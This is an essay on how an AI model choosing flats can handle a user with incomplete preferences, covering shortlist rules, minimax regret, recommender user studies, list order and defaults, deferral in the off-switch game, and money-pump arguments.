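For A and B, the break-even weight is 0.5, so another question about them would be wasted. Suppose a flat F scores 8 for space and 5.7 for commute. It scores 5 points higher than B for space and 2.3 points lower for commute, so the break-even weight is 0.315. A question about F and B is worthwhile because the assistant does not yet know whether the user prefers one of them.

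The assistant can also attach probabilities to these possibilities. If it considers the lower end of the range equally likely to be anywhere from 0.286 to 0.333, there is a 38% chance that the user prefers F to B, a 62% chance that they have no preference, and no chance that they prefer B. A single-score model would combine the assistant's ignorance and the user's indecision into one probability of picking F.

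Gaussian processes extend this to utilities of unknown shape. In Benavoli and colleagues' method, the learner keeps a probability distribution over all the user's utilities. For a new menu, it can calculate the probability that the user would tick only A, only B, or both. A high probability of both would indicate that the user is undecided (or indifferent, since the method does not separate the two). Similar probabilities for all three would indicate that the learner cannot predict the user's choice. The version that picks a single best number of utilities still leaves out some uncertainty, because several numbers may predict the choices almost equally well. A more cautious method would keep all of these numbers and weight their predictions by how well each fits the choices.

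The set can also change because the user's preferences change. Suppose the user could not judge a trade of 2 points of space for 1 of commute last month but now readily accepts it. They may have settled on a weight of 0.35, at which the trade is worthwhile. Both answers can be correct for the time when the user gave them, but a learner that assumes fixed utilities would treat one as a mistake and average the two. An assistant should therefore record when the user gave each answer and rely more on recent ones.

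## Which options should the assistant show?

If a user ranked every flat, the assistant could show them the top one. But a user whose weights range from 0.3 to 0.7 may have no top flat, and several reasonable rules for choosing which flats to show then give different lists.

### Five rules applied to three flats

Recall that A scores 8 for space and 3 for commute, B scores 3 and 8, and C scores 5 and 5.

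| Rule | Result for A, B and C | What the rule assumes about the utility set |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated: keep every flat to which the user prefers no other | A, B and C | Nothing beyond the user's preferences |
| Best-for-some: keep every flat that scores highest at some acceptable weight | A and B | It includes every acceptable weight |
| Maximin: choose the highest worst score | C, with 5 against 4.5 for A and B | Scores are comparable across weights |
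| Minimax regret: choose the smallest maximum regret | C, with 1.5 against 2 for A and B | Differences in score are comparable across weights |
| Average: choose the highest average score | A and B, with 5.5 against 5 for C | Differences are comparable, and each weight has a probability |

C is undominated but never the best of the three, since either A or B scores at least 5.5 at every weight. A flat's regret at a given weight is the gap between its score and the best available score. A's largest regret is 2, at w = 0.3, where B scores best. C's regret is 1.5 at both ends of the range and smaller in between.

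The last three rules give each flat a single score, so they rank pairs that the user does not. Averaging ranks A+ above B by 5.75 to 5.5, and maximin does the same by 4.65 to 4.5. The user does not see either margin as a reason to prefer A+.

These rules also depend on details that the user's preferences don't settle. Suppose the assistant represents the user by the scores at the two ends of the range. Adding 3 to every score at w = 0.3 doesn't change the user's preferences, but it raises A's worst score to 6.5, so maximin switches from C to A. Adding a constant doesn't affect minimax regret, but doubling every score at w = 0.3 raises A's maximum regret to 4 and C's to 3 while B's stays at 2, so the rule switches to B. An assistant that uses either rule needs a reason to think that a point at one weight is worth as much to the user as a point at another.

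The best-for-some rule makes no comparisons across weights, but the assistant must apply it over the whole range of weights. A flat H that scored 6 for both space and commute would be best at w = 0.5, by 6 to 5.5, although B beats it at w = 0.3 and A beats it at w = 0.7. The two end weights are enough to represent the user's preferences between pairs of flats, but an assistant that looked for the best flat at only those weights would leave H off the list.

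### Does the middling flat belong on the list?

The main argument for leaving C out is that the user would rather toss a coin between A and B than take C. Evren gives a similar example, in which an academic books a restaurant for a guest who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian food, and a third serves both but less well. Neither specialist is better than the third restaurant, but picking one of them at random may be.

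Evren also proves that if a utility set includes all the averages of its members, as the full range of weights does, then the best-for-some options are exactly those that remain undominated when the person can also choose lotteries over the options. (As before, Evren treats ties at the edge of the range differently.) A graph of each flat's score at w = 0.3 against its score at w = 0.7 shows why. C, at (5, 5), lies below the line that joins A at (4.5, 6.5) to B at (6.5, 4.5), so no straight line through C has all the other flats below it. H, at (6, 6), lies above the line from A to B, so one can draw a straight line through H with the other flats below it. The slope of such a line corresponds to a weight at which H is best.

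The cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, favour C only if the user won't leave the choice to chance. A coin toss between A and B has a worst expected score of 5.5 and a maximum regret of 1, so it beats C under both rules.

All of this assumes that the user cares only about the weighted scores. Someone might instead want a home that is tolerable in both respects. A coin toss cannot provide that, because the user ends up in a lopsided flat either way. If such a user judged flats by multiplying the two scores, C would get 25 and A and B would get 24 each. Adding this function to the utility set makes C a best-for-some option. The assistant can then show C under the same rule because it has learned more about the user.

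Two questions about trades can reveal a taste for balance. Moving from A to C gives up 3 points of space for 2 of commute, which is worthwhile only if w is below 0.4. Moving from B to C gives up 3 points of commute for 2 of space, which is worthwhile only if w is above 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a user who is sure they would make both moves cares about something the weights don't capture. The user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would answer "I can't say" to both questions.

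If the answers fit the weights, the assistant can leave C off a short list. If it hasn't asked, it seems better to include C, since leaving it out could hide the flat the user would like most, while including it adds only one line to the screen. However, C may attract some users who only want to escape a difficult decision, since average options did better in Dhar and Simonson's experiments when people had to choose.

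### The theory behind the two shortlists

Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, traces the two shortlists to different ideas about rational choice. Amartya Sen argued that a reasonable person can choose any undominated option, which Sen calls maximal, and needs no complete ranking to do so. For a finite list, choices come from a preference in this way, provided that its strict preferences never run in a circle, exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

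- **Contraction.** An option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Expansion.** An option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test called E-admissibility. An option passes if it has the highest expected utility under at least one combination of probability distribution and utility function that the person regards as permissible. When the flats' scores are known, only the utility function varies, so the test becomes the best-for-some rule.

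Best-for-some choice violates expansion, because C passes the test in {A, C} and in {B, C} but fails it in {A, B, C}. The assistant therefore cannot produce a best-for-some list by comparing flats two at a time, even if it checks every pair.

Every option on the best-for-some list is also on the undominated list. De Bock (2020) notes this in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, where a set of probability distributions plays the role of the range of weights, and gives axioms that characterise each rule. To compute the best-for-some list, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) starts from the undominated options and solves a linear programme for each one. For each undominated flat, the programme looks for an acceptable weight at which that flat scores at least as high as every other. C would need a weight that is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, so it is left off the list.

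In 1981, Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski characterised the choices of someone who has a fixed set of complete rankings and picks whatever comes first in at least one of them. Such choices satisfy contraction and one further condition, that removing rejected options from a menu never makes another rejected option acceptable. The two conditions together are equivalent to path independence, which the economist Charles Plott had introduced. If c(S) is the set of options chosen from S, path independence requires that

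c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T)).

This property lets an assistant with 10,000 listings make a shortlist from each batch, then a final shortlist from those shortlists, and get the same result as if it had considered all the listings at once. When a new flat comes on the market, the assistant needs to compare it only with the current shortlist.

Minimax regret does not have this property. Comparing flats in batches can lead the assistant to recommend the one it would rate worst if it compared them all at once. Suppose a flat G scores 10 for space and 0.5 for commute. From {A, B, C, G}, minimax regret selects A, with a maximum regret of 2, and G does worst, with 3.15. But an assistant that first considered {A, B, C} would keep C. It would then select G over C, because G's maximum regret is now 1.65 and C's is 2.15.

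Undominated choice is also path independent when preferences are transitive, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one shortlist over the other. Every undominated flat comes first in some complete ranking that agrees with the user's preferences. For C, one such ranking is C, A, B, but no acceptable weight produces it. Whether C belongs on the list depends on whether the assistant should allow for rankings that no weight produces. A user's taste for balance would be a reason to allow for them.

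### Cutting a long shortlist

With many listings and several criteria, even the best-for-some list can be too long to show. The assistant can then look for a shortlist that covers the utility set, so that whichever weight the user settles on, at least one flat on it scores close to the best available. A shortlist's regret at a given weight is the best score among all the flats minus the best score on the shortlist. Its maximum regret, the largest such gap over the whole range of weights, measures how well it covers the set.

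For the menu {A, B, C, G}, some of the possible lists compare as follows:

| Flats shown | Maximum regret | Weight at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| B and G | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| A, B and G | 0 | |

A is the best flat to show alone, but the best pair does not include it. Choosing the flats that do best individually is therefore a poor way to build a list. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give an even clearer example with five items. The item with the smallest maximum regret on its own, 0.5, is not the best item at any weight. Every pair that includes it has a maximum regret of at least 0.45, while the best pair has 0.07.

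Ranking by expected score has the same weakness. In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from earlier work, a shop doesn't know whether a customer is a video editor who cares only about processor speed or a traveller who cares only about battery life. Two middling laptops have the highest expected value, 0.55 each. If the shop shows those two, the customer's choice is worth 0.6 on average. If it shows the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life, the choice is worth 1.

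A list can also serve as a question, because the user's pick reveals something about their preferences. One might expect the most informative list to differ from the most useful one. But Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that the list of a given length with the highest expected value as a recommendation is also the best question of that length. The later paper proves the same for maximum regret, in three steps:

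1. After the user picks from a list, the assistant can recommend either that item or something better. The regret that remains after using the list as a question is therefore never more than its regret as a recommendation.
2. Replace each item on the list with whatever the assistant would recommend if the user picked it. The new list has no more regret as a recommendation than the old one had as a question, because the user can now choose directly among those follow-up recommendations.
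3. Suppose some list were a better question than the best recommendation list. Replacing its items as in step 2 would produce a recommendation list better than the best one, which is impossible.

The replacement in step 2 can also improve a list. Suppose the list starts as A and B. If the user picks B, their weight is at most 0.5, and B remains the best recommendation. If they pick A, their weight is at least 0.5, and G replaces A because its maximum regret is 0.25, compared with 0.65 for A. The new list is B and G, and repeating the step changes nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier call this method query iteration. It is fast but can stop at a list that isn't the best.

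A greedy method starts with the item that has the highest expected value, then keeps adding whichever item most increases the expected value of the user's pick. If users always pick their favourite, a greedy list of two items has at least 75% of the best possible expected value, and a greedy list of any length has at least 63%.

These results mostly hold when users make occasional mistakes. If users pick each inferior item with the same small probability, the best list of up to a given length is still the best question. If their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best list is nearly the best question. For a pair, the loss is at most the difference in value between two items when the user would pick the better one only 57% of the time.

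Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users, partly with a database of 187 student rentals. After five questions, their regret-based lists had lower maximum regret than lists of the items that performed best individually, at every list length. These simulations show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but they don't show how real people respond to the lists.

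One of those assumptions is that the user has a single true utility function. The assistant can choose recommendations without it, because B and G cover the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 whether or not the user has a settled weight. The regrets do compare points across weights, though, so a different scale could favour a different pair. The assumption matters more when the assistant learns from picks, because it can infer less from an undecided user's pick. If a user with a settled weight picks B over G, that weight is at most 0.52. If an undecided user picks B, the assistant can infer only that their range of weights doesn't lie entirely above 0.52. So it should let users say that they could go either way, as with the questions about trades.

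### What user studies of recommenders found

Recommender studies mostly support short, varied lists. In 2010, Dirk Bollen and colleagues gave people lists of 5 or 20 recommended films. Longer lists of good films were more attractive but harder to choose from, and people were not necessarily more satisfied with their choice.

Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016), in *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, changed how much the recommended films differed while keeping their predicted quality similar. The recommender predicted ratings from hidden features of each film, weighted by the user's estimated tastes. A varied list contained films with similar predicted ratings but different strengths, much like A and B. Participants found the varied lists more attractive and easier to choose from. Short, varied lists satisfied them as much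 as the usual list of top predictions and took less effort to choose from.

This is somewhat surprising, since people in experiments with gambles had the most trouble ranking options that were far apart. A possible explanation is that people don't need to rank two films to pick one for the evening. Little is at stake, and they can watch the other tomorrow. The result may not carry over to flats, where a wrong choice is expensive to undo.

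The best length for a list probably depends on the setting. In a field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers, reported in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, the chance of buying a recommended product rose and then fell as the retailer recommended more products. Purchases are better evidence of an effect on behaviour than satisfaction ratings, but purchase records alone cannot show whether shoppers with long lists were undecided or just tired of reading.

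The layout of a list may matter less than its contents. *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces* reports a study in which 150 people used a recipe recommender with a single list, a grid or several themed lists. The study did not reproduce the differences in difficulty and satisfaction that earlier studies found between layouts.

Assistants based on language models can also rearrange a list during a conversation. In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built a cinema-booking assistant on GPT-5.4 that records users' stated preferences and marks each as hard ("must") or soft ("ideally"). It then filters or sorts the options on screen, adds details to them, or highlights some. In a study with 33 people, final bookings made with this assistant left fewer hard preferences unmet than those made with an assistant that only gave advice in the chat. Participants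 also made fewer selections along the way that went against their stated preferences. The success rate and the time taken did not differ significantly.

Each task in the study came with requirements, such as a child-friendly film on Saturday at the nearest cinema. The results therefore show that the assistant helped people follow preferences they had stated, but not that it would help someone who could not rank two cinemas. The distinction between hard and soft preferences is still useful for choosing flats. If a user says they would "ideally" live near a park, an assistant that filtered out flats that weren't near one would be treating the park as a strict requirement when the user has not settled how much it matters.

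### When the order of the list decides

Any list puts one option first. The order makes little difference to a user who prefers A+ to A and sees both, because they will choose A+ either way. But a user who does not rank A against B has no such reason to pass over the flat listed first.

Raluca Ursu (2018) studied hotel searches in which the travel website Expedia had randomly ordered the results. Hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but among people who had already clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. So order may matter mainly because it affects which options people look at. If so, order would matter much more when A is on the first page and B is on the fifth than when both are side by side on one screen.

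Preselecting an option can have a larger effect. In an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. If undecided people keep to their current plan, as Bewley assumes, defaults should be especially powerful for unranked pairs. The user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would then keep whichever of A+ and B the assistant preselected. The experiment did not test whether the people who followed the default were undecided, and some may have followed it because they took it as a recommendation or didn't bother to change it.

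Whoever sets the order can therefore influence undecided users without showing them anything worse. Suppose A and B are typical flats in two large developments, and 1,000 undecided users see one of each. If 60% take whichever comes first and the rest take the other, B's developer can increase its lettings from 400 to 600 by paying to move B from second place to first. An auditor would find nothing wrong if they checked only whether the assistant ever placed a flat above one that the user preferred.

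Ranking by predicted clicks can have the same effect even if nobody pays. If B happens to come first, it gets 600 clicks to A's 400. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those clicks gives B a lead of about 0.41, so B stays first, and the next batch of clicks seems to confirm its prediction. If the assistant shuffled the order for each user, both flats would get about 500 clicks, and the false lead would disappear.

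When a user's preferences don't rank two options, the best policy seems to be to shuffle them and record the order the user saw. Shuffling does not remove the effect of position on any one user, but it prevents a sponsor or an early accident from pushing thousands of users the same way. If an assistant accepts payment for placement, it should say so beside the listing and tell the user that their stated preferences did not put that flat first.

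### Showing an unranked pair

The assistant should remove dominated options before it shows a pair. If A stays on the list with A+ and B, it may draw people towards A+ through the attraction effect, even though A has no bearing on whether A+ is better than B. Companies have a commercial reason to leave A in, because Dhar's students were less likely to put off choosing when the second product was clearly inferior. But a user who chooses A+ because it looks good beside A has not learned how A+ compares with B.

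The user's answers to the seven questions about trades showed that their range lay somewhere between 0.29 and 0.71. The assistant should use those outer limits when it removes flats, because a wider range makes fewer flats dominated. If it used too narrow a range, it could hide a flat the user would have chosen, without the user finding out.

Next, the assistant can state the trade-off, for example, "A has a second bedroom. B is 25 minutes closer to your work. Nothing you have told me makes one better for you than the other." Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which spoken assistants worked better when they organised options around the user's preferences and described the trade-offs. Those studies support the first two sentences of the example more than the third. Telling users that their preferences don't favour either option could reassure them or make them more hesitant, and an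 experiment could compare the message with and without that sentence.

For larger decisions, an assistant could follow an example from public policy. Wang describes a project in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They plotted how the rules compared on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, identified the dominated rules, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. An assistant that knows something about its user's weights can rule out more options. For example, it can drop A when the earlier flat with 9 for space and 2.9 for commute is available, even though comparing the two flats on each criterion separately would not rule A out.

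Finally, the assistant should show the two flats side by side with neither preselected, and let the user keep both or postpone the choice. The evidence on defaults supports leaving both unselected. The options to keep both or postpone let an undecided user answer accurately, though adding them may also change which flat people pick.

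## What may the assistant do when the user has no preference to follow?

An assistant that only shows options can leave the choice to the user, but one with permission to act has to decide whether to use it. Suppose the user has reserved flat B and is travelling when flat A becomes available. A's landlord wants an answer within the hour, and taking A means giving up B. The assistant can switch to A, keep B, or message the user and hope for a reply. The user does not rank A against B, so the assistant can't choose between the flats by following the user's preferences.

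### When every utility agrees

Often the user's preferences settle the matter. Under the unanimity rule, the assistant acts when every function in the utility set favours acting, so it would swap A for A+ but not B for A. If the outcome is uncertain, the assistant compares expected scores at each weight. If it knows the user's range only roughly, it should again use the outer limits, so that if it errs, it is more likely to miss a good swap than to make one the user does not want.

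The rule can be very cautious, because it blocks a swap if even one function ranks the new option lower. Flat F from the earlier example scores 8 for space and 5.7 for commute. At w = 0.7 it beats B by 7.31 to 4.5, but at w = 0.3 it loses by 6.39 to 6.5, so the assistant keeps B. The user's preferences do not support comparing points across weights, so they give no basis for calling this a bad trade-off, though many people would.

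### Five fallbacks

When the utilities disagree, the assistant could keep B, as undecided people keep to their current plan in Bewley's model. An assistant that copies this inertia never swaps a flat for one the user likes less, and its behaviour is easy to predict. But the result depends on the user's starting point, which may be arbitrary, such as when it came from the order of an earlier list. A user who had reserved A would keep A, while one who had reserved B would miss out on even A+. Doing nothing may also harm the user, who could end up with no flat if the reservation on B runs out at midnight.

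If the user has reserved nothing and both flats will go today, the assistant could pick one arbitrarily. Neither pick would be a mistake, because there is no available flat that the user prefers to either one. Wang accepts picking arbitrarily between two holidays but finds it unfitting for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Choosing a home is somewhere between these two cases. An assistant that always picked the first listing would also favour one developer, as a fixed list order does.

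Tossing a coin avoids that bias, but this user doesn't prefer the toss to keeping B, because B still scores higher than the toss at w = 0.3. A toss can even be a mistake if the assistant overlooks a third flat. The earlier flat H, which scores 6 for both space and commute, scores half a point higher than the toss at every weight, although the user does not prefer H to A or to B. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) give a similar example in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One job package pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone might sensibly prefer the first package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes.

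The assistant may also be able to do something reversible, such as paying a small fee to hold A while keeping B. Suppose the user will soon settle on a weight, and every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely. Waiting to choose until then would give an average score of 6, compared with 5.5 for committing to either flat now, so the hold is worth up to half a point. If the user never settles, the fee is wasted. The unanimity rule does not support paying it, because at w = 0.3 B is already the better flat and the user gains nothing from the hold. An assistant that pays is relying on a forecast of the user's future preferences, and it should have the user's permission to spend money on that basis.

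Finally, the assistant can ask the user to choose. Only the user can decide how much each factor matters to them, and they will have to live in the flat. But asking takes up their time, A may be gone before they reply, and they may not have an answer. For a choice as important as a home, it seems best for the assistant to place a cheap hold on A and message the user, keeping B if no reply arrives in time. For a minor choice, such as a restaurant table, it could just toss a coin.

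### Acting, doing nothing or deferring

The assistance game provides a formal argument for handing choices back to the person. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version called the off-switch game. The machine can carry out a new plan at once, do nothing, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the person approve it or switch the machine off. The machine's payoff is the person's utility, which the machine has to estimate.

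If the user has one utility function and makes no mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as acting or doing nothing. Suppose the user has a settled weight, which the assistant thinks is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Moving the user from B to A and doing nothing both have an expected score of 5.5. Deferring has an expected score of 6.5, because the user will approve the move only if their weight is 0.7.

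Deferring can lose this advantage if the user makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant knows the weight is 0.6, so A is worth 6 and B is worth 5, and the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Deferring then averages 5.9, while moving the user to A without asking scores 6. In Benavoli and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 games with error-prone users, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the user's utility never deferred. This is a problem for undecided users, because forced choices make them look error-prone. An assistant that is certain of its estimate would then stop deferring to them, even though they have made no mistakes.

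Benavoli and colleagues therefore extend the game to users with several utilities who can decline to rank two options. The user approves a plan only if it is better than the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo, as Bewley assumed. If the user makes no mistakes and the assistant knows the utilities, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring. For a proposed move from B to A, the scores are:

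| Assistant's move | Result | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | A | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Do nothing | B | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Defer | The user keeps B | 6.5 | 4.5 |

No move dominates either deferring or acting here. The theorem shows only that deferring is never dominated, not that it is best, so it does not rule out moving the user to A without asking. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that the assistant takes no action when its moves are incomparable, but this rule does not follow from the theorem. Within the model, deferring is no better than doing nothing. The case for asking an undecided user has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the user's right to decide or the chance that they will make up their mind.

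Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that deferring is always dominated when the assistant knows the utilities and the user makes mistakes. This holds for clear improvements, such as replacing A with A+, but not for incomparable pairs. If the user approves the move from B to A half the time, deferring has an expected score of 5.5 at both ends of the range, and neither flat scores higher than that at both ends. So a user's tendency to make mistakes is a reason to act without asking only when the user prefers one of the options.

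### Hare's sugar case

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare asked what someone with incomplete preferences should do when they are also uncertain about the outcome. In a version of his puzzle with flats, two letting agents each have one flat to offer. A coin toss has decided which agent has A and which has B, and the assistant does not know the result. The agent on the left adds free storage, worth half a point of space. B+ is B with this storage.

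| Offer | If heads | If tails | Expected score at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A+ | B+ | 5.5 + 0.5w |
| Right | B | A | 5.5 |

The left offer has the higher expected value under every utility function, at 5.65 to 5.5 when w = 0.3 and 5.85 to 5.5 when w = 0.7. Yet the user does not prefer A+ to B, or B+ to A, so whichever way the coin fell, they would not prefer the left flat to the right one.

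Hare would take the left offer, which comes with the storage. His rule, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of completing the person's preferences, and the right offer never does. Francis and Gustafsson reach the same verdict by stochastic dominance, because the left offer gives the same chances as the right one, but of better flats.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), disagree. They defend Competitiveness, a principle that permits an act if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The right offer meets this condition, so the user may take either.

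One argument that the user need not prefer the left offer is that they know they would not prefer it if they learned the result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people cannot always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose both agents offer A, one adding storage if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. A user who does not know the result should be indifferent between the offers, even though they would certainly prefer one of them if they knew it.

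Another argument is that decisions matter only for their outcomes, and taking the left offer cannot give the user a flat they prefer to the one they would otherwise have had. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the reasons behind the user's preferences still count when the user has no overall ranking. Both offers average 5.5 for commute, but the left one averages 6 for space and the right one 5.5. The user cares about space, and nothing they care about favours the right offer on average.

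Francis and Gustafsson also argue for the left offer directly. They compare both offers with a third, which gives A on heads and B on tails. The left offer is better than the third however the coin lands. The third offer differs from the right one only in which flat goes with heads and which with tails, so the user should be indifferent between them. By transitivity, the user then prefers the left offer to the right one.

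A defender of Competitiveness has to reject either that indifference or transitivity. Francis and Gustafsson point out that the indifference is hard to deny when one outcome is plainly worse than the other, as with A and a condemned building. They then extend it to A and B using the sure-thing principle, which sets aside any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that any decision theory for such preferences must violate at least one of a handful of plausible constraints.

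An assistant choosing between the two offers can take the left one, since both views allow it. The disagreement matters more when the user already holds the right offer. The assistant should switch if it compares expected scores, but if it compares the flats under heads and then under tails, it finds no preference for switching and may keep the right offer. Switching seems better, especially for an assistant that serves many people. If 1,000 such users each have their own coin toss and the assistant switches for all of them, about 500 will get A+ and 500 will get B+, instead of 500 getting A and 500 getting B.

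The case also shows a gap in the result about deferring. Benavoli and colleagues say that deferring to a user who makes no mistakes is never dominated, even if the assistant is uncertain about the utilities. Suppose the user holds the right offer, and only the user knows how the coin fell. If the assistant defers, the user will refuse to switch either way, and the expected score is 5.5. If the assistant switches without asking, the expected score is 5.5 + 0.5w, which is higher at every weight. The proof assumes that deferring secures the better option under each utility separately, but it doesn't when the user keeps the status quo whenever their utilities conflict.

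An assistant that follows Bewley's inertia would suffer the same loss if it looked up the result of the toss. Whatever the result, it would find the two offers unranked and keep the right one. It can avoid this by choosing the left offer before it looks and treating that choice as the plan to keep.

### When does a question help?

Research on clarifying questions usually measures what a question is worth by how much the answer should improve the result. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking as

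E[max E(U(y) | answer)] − max E(U(y)),

where U(y) is the user's utility from outcome y and each maximum is over the outcomes the assistant could choose. For the user with a settled weight of either 0.3 or 0.7, asking "A or B?" is worth 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 point. If answering costs the user less effort than that, the assistant should ask.

An undecided user has no single U to put into the formula. If they answer "I can't say", the scores of A and B don't change at any weight. The assistant still learns that it should stop asking and use a fallback, and the question might prompt the user to make up their mind, but it cannot uncover a preference that does not exist. If the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be settled or undecided, the question is worth half a point on average. It is therefore worth asking once if the burden on the user is 0.2 points, but not again after the user has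 said "I can't say".

The recent studies mostly cover users who have an answer. M R and colleagues start with a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details, and train a model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The model's reward is the share of hidden details it recovers. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped users match reference images more closely while asking fewer questions. The participants had a picture to match and the simulated users had a complete description, so a right answer existed in both cases.

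*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how many questions an assistant should ask before guessing the rest of a user's preferences. In its model, each user has a yes-or-no preference about each of n features. If the assistant asks k questions and then makes B wrong guesses, the user's utility is n − k − B, so a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does. Asking can still raise utility overall because preferences tend to be correlated, so one answer helps the assistant guess others. Suppose there are ten features and two equally common types of user with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences has a 10% chance of differing from what is typical of their type. With no questions, the assistant gets half the features wrong on average, and the expected utility is 5. One question raises it to about 7.4, but a second lowers it to about 6.6.

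Park and colleagues also show that asking more questions can reduce the disadvantage for users with unusual tastes, whom an assistant would otherwise treat like the majority. But in their model, every guess is either right or wrong. If a user has no preference about some features, asking about those features takes time without preventing any errors. An assistant that used this model to plan its questions could therefore ask an undecided user too many.

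*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, comes closer to testing half-formed preferences. Its simulated users may leave a requirement unstated, be flexible about one, ask for something unavailable, or form a preference only when the assistant mentions a relevant fact. For instance, a runner may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the assistant shows them a shoe that has one. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models struggled most with unavailable requests and preferences prompted by new facts, and telling them to reason about uncertainty did not help.

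This matters for the flats because a user who cannot answer "A or B?" may have a clear view after learning that A is above a bar that stays open until 2 a.m. But *ACCORD* defines success as satisfying a list of preferences written in advance. Even a "triggered" preference is in the simulated user's script from the start, with an instruction to reveal it only when the assistant brings up the subject. Flexible preferences have fixed partial scores, such as 4 out of 10 when the assistant fails to meet one. None of these three measures of success rewards an assistant for recognising that a user has no ranking.

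### Decisions too fast or too frequent to hand back

Some assistants have no time to ask the user. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on a single journey, and that handing them all to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. The same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems. Wang therefore suggests concentrating on decisions that an AI agent does not have to make very fast or very often.

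An assistant that looks for flats may have to accept or decline 20 viewing times a day, some of which are taken within minutes, but it will sign a lease perhaps once a year. For the frequent decisions, the user can choose a rule in advance instead of approving each one. Policymakers do something similar for donated livers when they choose a rule that then ranks the patients automatically.

The user might tell the assistant to book any viewing that fits their diary, to hold a flat only when holding is free, and never to sign anything without asking. Many people could state such rules even if they could not rank flat A against flat B. But a rule can stop working well when circumstances change. Holding flats only when it is free is a good default when they stay on the market for weeks, but free holds might be impossible to get in a busy month. The assistant should record which unranked offers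 it declined and which rule it applied, so that the user can change the rule if they dislike the results.

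## Can a series of acceptable choices leave the user worse off?

Suppose the user has flat A+, and the assistant may take any undominated option. On Monday, B comes onto the market. The user does not prefer A+ to B, so the assistant swaps A+ for B. By Thursday, someone else has taken A+, and A is available. The user does not prefer B to A either, so the assistant swaps B for A. The user ends up with A, which has the same commute as A+ but half a point less space. Neither swap went against a preference, but A scores lower than A+ at every weight, by 0.15 points at w = 0.3 and 0.35 at w = 0.7.

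Mandler used this pair of swaps to test whether a person's preferences are incomplete. An assistant can make the same swaps by accident.

### Separate sessions and separate agents

The loss occurs only if A+ is no longer available by Thursday and the assistant ignores that the user once had it. If A+ were still available, it would dominate A, so the assistant would not take A. When the assistant considers only A and B, both are acceptable.

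An assistant that starts each session knowing only the current reservation and the latest listings will therefore make this mistake. Two agents that serve the same user without sharing a history will make it too. One might propose B to shorten the user's commute, while the other proposes A to get more space. Suppose 1,000 users hold A+, and in each session the assistant swaps half of the time when the user ranks neither flat above the other. After the first session 500 users have B, and after the second 250 of them have A.

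Such losses can add up. The assistant could move the user from A++, which scores 9 for space, to B+ (B with storage), then to A+, B and finally A. The user does not rank any of these flats against the next one, but after the four swaps their flat scores one point lower for space.

### The money-pump argument for completeness

Philosophers have used sequences like this to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such trades to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, starting with completeness. He requires that the person know all the offers in advance, because someone who loses out to a better-informed trader is not necessarily irrational.

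The two swaps above are one of his examples, and he accepts that they make a poor swindle. The user's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. A swindler might give up B for A+ and then find that the user keeps B. Gustafsson therefore looks for a forcing pump, in which the person would be irrational not to go along at each step. He begins by arguing that the first swap was a mistake:

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with A when one could have kept A+.
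2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one choice in it is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. Only the options still open matter at that point, and the user does not prefer B to A.
4. The first swap must therefore be irrational. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person will in fact do later, so it is irrational even if they would have stopped at B.

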